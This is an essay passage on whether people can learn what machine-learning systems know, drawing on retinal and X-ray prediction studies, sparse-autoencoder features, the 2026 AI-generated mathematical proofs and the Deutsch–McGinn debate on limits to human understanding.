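Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on data from 284,335 patients to predict sex. The networks reached an AUC of 0.97, which means that given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, they would pick out the man's 97 percent of the time. Heat maps of the areas that most affected the prediction mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they don't show whether the networks used the disc's size, brightness or outline.

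In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, turned such hints into differences that people could learn. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs and made heat maps. They also used a program to alter photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or female. The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and a sharper optic disc. From these observations they wrote 14 hypotheses they could test by measurement. Nine held in 100 new photographs, and five of those held again in another 400. In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

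The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after the lesson, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose the male eye in each.

| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
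| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and ended clearly above it. Scores were higher during practice than afterwards, perhaps because the feedback had stopped or the practice pairs were easier. The ophthalmologists' experience with retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with an earlier study of sexing day-old chicks, in which novices quickly matched professionals after learning one distinguishing feature. In both cases, the feature seems to have been harder to find than to learn.

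A score on pairs measures the same thing as an AUC, so the people and the networks are roughly comparable, although the photographs differed. Participants came close to the team's own network, which inspired their lesson and had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of images and 0.73 on another. They were still 31 percentage points behind Poplin and colleagues' network, which had about 540 times as many training images. The lesson raised their score about a third of the way from chance to that network's level.

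The five differences are too small to close this gap. For the largest, the male and female averages are 0.30 standard deviations apart. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, someone who judged only by a difference of d standard deviations would be right on Φ(d/√2) of pairs, which is 58 percent here. Combining all five perfectly would give 65 percent if they were independent, but probably less because longer vessels also tend to have more branches. Participants therefore got about as much from these features as anyone could, and may have learned something extra from the practice pairs.

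Other cues must account for the rest. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* correctly identified sex in 85.4 percent of healthy eyes from a second hospital, but in only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This suggests the fovea carries part of the signal, yet none of the five confirmed features involves it. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

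### Recorded race in X-rays

Researchers have had less success in explaining how networks identify a patient's recorded race from X-rays, a task radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 with X-rays, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They define race as a social and legal category that patients report themselves, and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry.

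The team tried to remove the signal by degrading chest X-rays. The results below come from the 2022 paper and its preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). The rows don't all compare the same racial groups, so small differences between them mean little.

| Change to the images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Dim the brightest areas, which hides bone density | 0.96 |
| Shrink to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
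| Black out any one of nine squares | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Keep only one of nine squares | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Add noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.64 to 0.72 |

Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. In another test, the team filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture. Networks trained on these images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were X-rays. Noise and blur lowered the scores more, but the team added them only to the test images. A network trained on noisy or blurred images might have done better, so the lower scores don't show that noise and blur removed the information.

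The obvious explanations were also too weak. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and diagnoses at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65.

Later work found some of the sources of this signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, without information about where the pixels are, is enough to predict race better than chance. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the signal to how staff take the images, including the angle of view. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributes the predictions largely to causes outside biology.

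Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race from X-rays within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment. This doesn't rule out differences in how staff take the images, because one hospital may X-ray some patients standing and others in bed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, did poorly at other hospitals, and seemed to rely on characteristics that merely differ between groups. But nobody seems to have shown how much of the X-ray result each cause explains, or compiled a list of cues that together reproduce it.

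It is also unclear how much networks use this information when they diagnose disease. For *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network only to find disease, then tested how well its internal numbers predicted race. The AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in a similar test in the preprint. They had selected their images more carefully and altered them at random during training. *Drop the shortcuts* found that such alterations make demographic information harder to detect. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's images, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but made no difference on images from the original hospital.

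Few people would want doctors to learn to identify race from medical images, but doctors need to know when a diagnostic system is using it. Gichoya and colleagues warn that if a system misdiagnosed all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images. A hospital can still catch such a failure by comparing error rates between recorded racial groups, without anyone having to name the feature the system uses.

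### Teaching with generated image pairs

When nobody can describe a difference, a teacher can show the same image with and without it. Early versions of this approach highlighted parts of real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), people learning to tell two bird species apart scored 72.4 percent with highlighted regions and 61.7 percent without, a difference that could easily have been chance. In *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), learners scored 82.1 percent with better-matched regions, on images chosen to favour the paper's method.

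Newer methods generate the second image. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained an image generator together with a classifier, then searched for separate attributes that change the classifier's prediction. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists saw each image with one attribute turned up or down. They recognised known signs of disease and found differences between male and female retinas that were new to the literature. They also linked eye makeup to the prediction of low haemoglobin. A heat map that highlighted the eyelids could have led a doctor to mistake makeup for a sign of anaemia.

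Lang and colleagues did not test whether people could use the attributes to classify new images. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, did run such a test. Their method uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, and works in four steps:

1. Encode every image in two categories as a list of numbers that represents its content.
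2. Average the lists in each category and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction Δc.
3. For one image with the list c, work out the noise from which the diffusion model would rebuild it.
4. Generate a new image from the same noise with the list c + ωΔc, where ω sets the strength of the change.

For example, keeping the noise preserves the individual butterfly, while changing the list moves it towards the other species. About 50 images per category are usually enough.

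Participants learned to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, and to tell apart simulated black holes in two magnetic states that astronomers call MAD and SANE. In each of three groups, ten people studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images.

| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Images and videos from the best rival method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
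| Images and videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The black-hole videos highlighted how even the wisps of gas are and how strongly a bright ring stands out. Chiquier and colleagues report that experts had not identified these features. Participants who had never studied black holes could therefore learn a distinction that had no established description in the field.

The distinction was not very hard, however, since people who saw only labelled images already scored 79 percent. One known difference between the butterflies, the black line across the viceroy's wing, can be described in a sentence, but no group was told about it, so the experiment doesn't show that image pairs teach better than a verbal description when one is available. The groups were also small, and the test came immediately after the lesson.

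People can also learn the wrong thing from image pairs. When Chiquier and colleagues turned images of one species of grass into images of another, the background changed more than the plant, because one species grows in dry places and the other in humid ones. Doctors who studied X-ray pairs made this way might learn to recognise a technician's settings. Because the method subtracts averages, it would also miss a feature that is stronger than usual in half of a category and weaker in the other half. A good next experiment would be to give ophthalmologists generated pairs of male and female retinas and test whether they beat 66 percent.

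### Features inside language models

Nobody can look at a language model's features directly, so researchers first have to separate them. The individual numbers, or activations, that encode a token (a word or part of one) at a given layer rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that converts the list of these numbers, x, into a much longer list, h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from h. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version:

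minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list x̂, the second penalises using many entries of h at once, and λ sets the balance between them. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the values of W and b. Each entry of h is a feature, which researchers hope stands for a single recognisable thing, such as mentions of the sea.

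An autoencoder can produce too many features for people to read through, so language models usually write the descriptions. A model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and suggests what they have in common. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the description's score is the share of correct predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50.

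This score can be misleading. Suppose that four passages activate a feature, four don't, and the description is "contains words". It fits all eight passages, so a judge who relies on it gets half of them right. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter formula:

score = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the share of activating passages that the description matches, and r⁻ is the share of other passages that it excludes. The description "contains words" excludes nothing, so it scores zero.

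Other tests have found some scores too high and others too low. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features with new text written to fit their descriptions. For eight features with scores above 0.9, the text never activated the feature, although badly written test passages may explain three of these cases. Other features had scores of 0.6 or less but tended to look understandable when people read the examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that the data behind such scores also contain structural shortcuts.

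There seems to be no reliable figure from 2025 or 2026 for the share of features that lack a good description, and any figure would depend on the autoencoder, the score and the pass mark. The share of activation variance (how much the network's internal values differ from token to token) that lacks a good description would be more informative, because it gives more weight to features that contribute more to the activations. That share must also include the variance the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. If they accounted for 65 percent, and good descriptions covered a hypothetical 70 percent of that, more than half of the total variance would have no good description.

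### Three explanations for an unnamed feature

A feature may lack a name because the method cut up the network's representation badly, because the feature is real but foreign to people, or because it is the sum of many weak cues. Different evidence supports each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cut | The feature vanishes when researchers retrain the autoencoder or change its size | Several methods find the same feature |
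| Real but foreign | Several networks have the feature, and altering it changes their outputs in a consistent way | Familiar measurements reproduce it |
| Many weak cues | Familiar measurements, each weak alone, together reproduce the network's answers | Removing one cue destroys most of the signal |

Sparse autoencoders are known to divide concepts in ways that make features hard to interpret. A feature for words that begin with "s" may fail to activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature covers that word. The first feature then looks erratic, although the model has only learned something about spelling that people also know. A feature that makes no sense word by word may also be obvious over a paragraph, and *Beyond Token Scale* computes features over chunks of text instead of single tokens.

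To find out whether a feature is real but foreign to people, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on a description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. If people succeed but can't say why, the feature is coherent and lacks only a name. If only networks succeed, the feature may be foreign, or the difference may be too fine for people to perceive. Researchers could then train people on many examples with feedback before concluding that they can't learn it.

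Weak cues could explain the retina result without any concept foreign to people. Suppose each cue separates men from women by 0.25 standard deviations, about the average for the five confirmed differences. Someone who combines n independent cues perfectly can then tell the man from the woman in a share Φ(0.25 × √(n/2)) of pairs. Five cues give 65 percent, 20 give 79 percent, and about 113 give the 97 percent of Poplin and colleagues' network. A single cue with a difference of 2.7 standard deviations would do equally well, so the calculation shows only that weak cues are enough. Delavari and colleagues also cite a study in which Yamashita and colleagues tested about 40 ordinary measurements of the retina. Together, the measurements that differed between the sexes identified sex correctly 77.9 percent of the time. This supports the explanation, although Yamashita and colleagues did not correct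 for the number of measurements they tried.

The X-ray results fit weak cues too, since blacking out any one square made little difference. But a single cue present across the whole image, such as overall contrast, could produce the same result, and the experiment with shades of grey suggests that part of the signal comes from such a cue. To test how much, researchers could adjust the images so that every racial group has the same distribution of greys, then train a new network. If its AUC stayed above 0.9, most of the signal would have to come from something other than that distribution.

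Each explanation needs a different response. If the extraction method cut a feature badly, researchers need a better method. If the feature is foreign to humans, people may need a lesson built from examples or image pairs. If there are many weak cues, naming them all would not be enough, because a doctor can't estimate 113 quantities from a photograph and add them up in their head. A lesson could teach the strongest few, as Delavari and colleagues' did, but the doctor would need a computer for the rest.

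## AI proofs of 2026 and the attempt to understand them

In the last months of 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computers quickly confirmed the proofs, but mathematicians have found it much harder to work out what they can learn from the proofs. A machine's proof should still be easier to learn from than the output of a network that analyzes retinal images, because the proof includes the reasons for its conclusion and the network's output does not.

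### Three proofs of very different length

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved it can. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the solution as a vortex, in a fluid under an outside force, that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

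The proof is 166 pages long. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens. If a page holds about 1,000 tokens, the agents wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for each token in the proof, so a proof's length is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

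The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. SBS's *167년 난제까지 AI가?* gives the example of one million, where the formula predicts 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. For one million, the hypothesis limits the error to about 550.

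Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November. He published a four-page note and a program in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the program's length as 17,374,215 lines. The note also mentioned a machine-written draft in English of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many newspapers repeated. The Lean program is real, but three days after the release Alpöge said that the page count was a joke and apologised for the confusion, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports.

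Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem is five pages long. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic posted it on 2 December. An operator is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator sends every vector in it to a vector in the same subspace. For example, the operator that sends (x, y) to (2x + y, 3y) keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Such a Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

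### What a computer check establishes

All three proofs have formal versions that passed computer checks. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows logically from earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

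A program can pass this test without proving the intended theorem, because its author may have stated the wrong theorem or assumed something that needed proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore confirmed that Alpöge's program proves the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's standard library, Mathlib, defines it, and relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. Of the independent checkers he ran, one accepted the proof in just over three minutes and another in under 28 minutes.

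Writing a formal proof used to be the most laborious part. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours to formalize a page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long. By that estimate, the 166 pages would have taken people 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI needed 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and many agents presumably worked at once, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the time saved is enormous on any reasonable assumption.

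A successful check shows that a theorem is true, which a mathematician may already believe. In Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026), James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, says the Riemann proof gives him little for now because he never doubted the hypothesis. Someone who was 99 percent sure of it gains only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, from learning that it is true.

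HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, in which the mathematician Ken Ono said that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Because of the proof, many of their results now hold without that condition. Mathematicians who can't follow the proof can still use these results without having learned the machine's concept, as biologists do with AlphaFold's predictions.

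### Following the steps and gaining an idea

A reader who has followed every step of a proof, and not just checked it, may still not see why it works. One of the masters whom Roycroft consulted had the same difficulty with the chess endgame of queen against two bishops. Mathematicians most want a proof to give them an idea they can use on another problem, which is what transfer means in mathematics.

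By this standard, the Navier–Stokes paper had achieved little in its first two weeks. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't distinguish important parts from routine ones or explain how its ideas connect. "As of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," he said. His objection was to the exposition rather than the mathematics, since he thought the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting.

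People may be able to get some of the ideas from related results that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge published on the same day as OpenAI. The two had been working on the problem with AI tools, and Computational Complexity (2026) traces their approach to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster admits that this work was rushed too, but says that the introduction contains all the key ideas. The introduction could help readers of OpenAI's paper if the two approaches are similar. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew about his and Alpöge's approach, while OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs.

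On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to SBS, they warned that a race to solve famous problems could make the field lose sight of understanding. Ten days later, OpenAI set up an independent mathematics advisory group to help review and share new results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement, is a member. The group may improve how OpenAI explains its proofs, but it has no say in how fast the company pursues new ones, so it can't give mathematicians time to catch up.

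### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says people might fail to understand a machine's proof because it is poorly explained or because it is so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. The Navier–Stokes paper seems to have the first problem. The Riemann proof initially seemed to have the second, since a person reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 145 years to finish it.

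Volunteers began trying to shorten the proof at once. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes the rh-trim project, which used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorem didn't depend on. This removed at most about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions that Claude had rewritten. The smaller one has about 76,000 lines, a cut of more than 99 percent.

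Deleting code had failed because little of it was unused, although much of it was unnecessary. Sernau explained that he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then repackaged the result. This exposed repetition across separate files. Some parts also needed new arguments, including one that removed material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory.

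Several people have tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The table combines figures from ITHome, Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

| Version | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean program | 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Michael Rubinstein's account of the ideas, incomplete | 22 November | 265 pages |
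| Readable Lean version by Sernau and colleagues | 25 November | about 300,000 lines |
| Compact Lean version by Sernau and colleagues | 25 November | about 76,000 lines |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition, written with AI | by early December | 1,155 pages |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's exposition, written with AI | by early December | 1,687 pages |

At one minute a line, reading the compact version would take about eight months of full-time work. That is probably too optimistic, because each line is denser. Even so, within five days, a proof that had seemed too long for anyone to read had become short enough to read in a human lifetime.

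The version for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Sernau's team gave it a clearer structure and added guidance, which made it longer but easier to learn from. The shortest formal proof is therefore not necessarily the best one for teaching, just as Feldman's formula lengths did not fully predict which categories people found hard.

### The idea behind the Riemann proof

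Alpöge named the central idea in his note. The idea comes from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes much of the note.

Stepanov's problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. His method constructs a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. For example, (t − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at t = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions. With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

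Mathematicians detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each link in the chain imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X links for a weighted count of the primes up to X, so the chain for primes below one million would have 1,000 links.

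Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has broken the argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple case, a whole number divisible by 2^100 is either zero or at least 2^100 in size, so showing that it is smaller proves that it is zero.

A very long proof can rest on an idea that takes a few paragraphs to outline, although nobody could rebuild the proof from those paragraphs. Alpöge himself only partly understood the proof beyond its outline. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them drew on a machine-written summary and, he warned, "might make zero sense".

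AI-written expositions might close the gap for others. A team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to turn the program into an article within days. Slijepčević said in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that translating the code mattered less than finding a much clearer logical structure. Lean can check a rewritten Lean proof, but an exposition in ordinary language can lose or distort a step without any automatic check catching it. By the end of November, nobody had independently reviewed the two longest expositions in full. Another reason to test these texts on readers is that language models' ratings of explanations did not predict what people learned in a trial by Lun Ai and colleagues.

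There is already some evidence that the method works on new problems. On 29 November, Axiom Math, an AI company, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of two kinds of number field. Its formal proof assumes three outside theorems. The method therefore seems to contain a concept that applies beyond the original problem. But if AI systems did most of the work, the extension is evidence that machines can reuse the concept, not that people have learned it.

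People still did not fully understand the proof in early December. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete account for human readers, and that Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. But less than two weeks had passed, and mathematicians often take years to absorb a major proof by a person.

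### What the length of a proof shows

The length of a first proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. For the Riemann hypothesis, that limit fell from 17.4 million lines on 20 November to 76,000 on 25 November. It may soon fall further. One person commented online that they had written about 70 percent of their own version in 35,000 lines, which would put the total at about 50,000 if the rest is no harder.

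Showing that no shorter proof exists is much harder. In a fixed formal language, a computer could in principle settle the question by checking every shorter text, whereas the shortest program can't be computed in general. But there are far too many texts to try. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^2,000 texts of just 1,000 characters. None of the 2026 proofs comes with a lower limit on how short a proof of the same result could be, so none is evidence of irreducible complexity.

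A formal proof also has to spell out background that a paper can cite. In Alpöge's program, the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest built tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. That argument alone is about 15 times as long as the entire compact version, so much of it was unnecessary too.

Converting lines into pages is hard for the same reason. ITHome estimated that the compact version would run to fewer than 1,300 pages, but it based the conversion on 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had made up. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London separately said he expected mathematicians to get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. The AI-assisted expositions are already below 10,000 pages and close to 1,000.

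ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* describes a post in which Alpöge says that the Riemann hypothesis should have a simple proof in the right framework, and that serious difficulties may mean the present framework is inadequate. This is an expert's intuition, not an argument that such a framework exists. If he is right, people may learn the most from a later version of the proof that replaces most of the original.

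The history of the invariant subspace problem is a reason not to judge a proof by its length. In the 1970s, Per Enflo found the first operator without an invariant subspace, on a Banach space. Banach spaces are more general than Hilbert spaces and need not have angles. Enflo's paper was more than 100 pages long and appeared only in the late 1980s. By then, Charles Read had found a more accessible example. In 2023, Enflo posted a short manuscript arguing that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, a claim that Claude's counterexample contradicts.

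Claude's paper is short partly because one counterexample refutes a general claim. It may still be hard to learn from. A reader could verify that the operator has no invariant subspace without seeing how anyone would think of such an operator, and in the first days after publication nobody had time to find out whether the construction helps with other problems.

### Older proofs that people never fully read

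Mathematicians have had unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They compiled a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that none of them could occur in such a map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

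In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues shortened the list to 633 arrangements and cut the rules for showing that the list is complete from 487 to 32. The simpler proof still relied on a computer, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* notes. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, says that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, half a century after it was first proved. Yet the strategy fits in a paragraph, and mathematicians have used the technique behind those rules on many other problems. Although no person has followed every step of the proof, mathematicians gained ideas from it, largely because people designed the strategy and left only the cases to the computer.

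The proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has been even harder to shorten. The problem is whether it is possible to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The proof of the positive half is a colouring that works. It takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte, and a patient person could check it against the roughly 9,500 triples. The proof of the negative half took about 200 terabytes. The team compressed it to 68 gigabytes, from which a computer can rebuild the proof, but that is still about 1,500 times a serious chess player's budget of 45 megabytes. Nobody seems to have published a version that a person could read.

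Most of that proof eliminates an immense number of possible colourings, and there may be no general reason why 7,825 is the first number to fail. Much of the Riemann program's length came from developing theory that other mathematicians can reorganise, cite and reuse. It is therefore more likely to yield a version people can learn from, even though it began with 17 million lines.

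## Whether some machine knowledge must stay untransferable

People who say that some machine knowledge will always be out of reach can mean at least four different things. Possible examples of such knowledge are the longest wins in the chess tablebases, which nobody can explain, and the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof, which nobody seems to have published in a readable version.

### Four claims about what people cannot learn

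| Claim | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge has no short description | A table of coin tosses | A shorter description |
| It has a fairly short description, but learning it would take more than a lifetime | A network 100 times the size of the 540-megabyte chess one, which would take about 2,000 years to read at 16 hours a day | A lesson that conveys the same choices in less time |
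| A person could learn it but could not carry it out in time | Playing chess by searching every continuation | A method that needs less calculation |
| No individual can hold it, but a community can | Everything that went into detecting the Higgs boson | One person who learns all of it |

These claims are independent. A table of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, yet a memory champion could learn it in a few minutes. Perfect chess has a very short description, but nobody can use it. Knowledge without a short description is therefore untransferable only if it is also too long to memorise. Knowledge spread across a community has already reached people in one sense, although no single person can apply all of it.

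### Deutsch's case that nothing is out of reach

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, denies that human understanding has any permanent limits. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

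The other possibility is that human brains can't carry out some of the computations that machines can. Deutsch rejects this because computers are universal, meaning that any of them can carry out any computation another can, given enough time and memory. In Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he says that computers belonging to visitors from Alpha Centauri could be faster and have more memory than ours, but could not otherwise do anything ours can't. Rees might reply that the visitors' brains have special parts for concepts that humans lack. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that any such part would itself be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. A device that computed the same signals could give a person the same ability.

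This argument is especially strong for machine concepts because a trained network is a program that people can pause, inspect and run again. Human computation can therefore reproduce every step in it.

But reproducing the steps may take far too long. Using each parameter of the chess network once would take about 85 years by hand, and a chess player may have only three minutes for a move. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist, and told Patel that some route-planning problems are too large for anyone to solve within the age of the universe.

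A person can also reproduce the steps without gaining any insight. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that with unlimited time and paper he could probably compute a gigantic value of the fast-growing Ackermann function without understanding the result. Similarly, someone who spent 85 years working through the chess network would have a single move and probably no idea why it was good.

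Deutsch treats explaining as more than computing, and he argues separately that an explanation only superhumans could understand would be no better than an appeal to the supernatural. This is the weaker part of his case, because a natural explanation can still be very long. If one took 10^12 bits to state, a person taking in 10 bits per second would need more than 3,000 years to read it.

Understanding machine knowledge in Deutsch's sense also requires less than learning to use it unaided. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties. Chess players understand tablebases in this way. They know how a program builds a tablebase and why the moves it gives are best, but this doesn't help them win with queen against rook. Deutsch could therefore be right that people can explain everything, even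 if much machine knowledge remains useless to a person without the machine.

### McGinn's case for closed minds

The best-known argument for permanent limits on human understanding comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, and McGinn sees no guarantee that humans can grasp everything. He imagines a mind whose every idea must copy something it has perceived. That mind might notice that the physical world needs explaining, but it could never form the idea of an atom.

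McGinn believes that humans are closed in this way to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He insists that the property is natural and seems miraculous only because of the limits of our minds, so his view avoids Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural. If people were closed to some machine concepts in the same way, longer lessons and better memories would not help them learn those concepts.

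However, nobody has shown that humans are closed to any particular concept. McGinn himself calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. Monkeys don't qualify, because they don't understand questions about electrons either.

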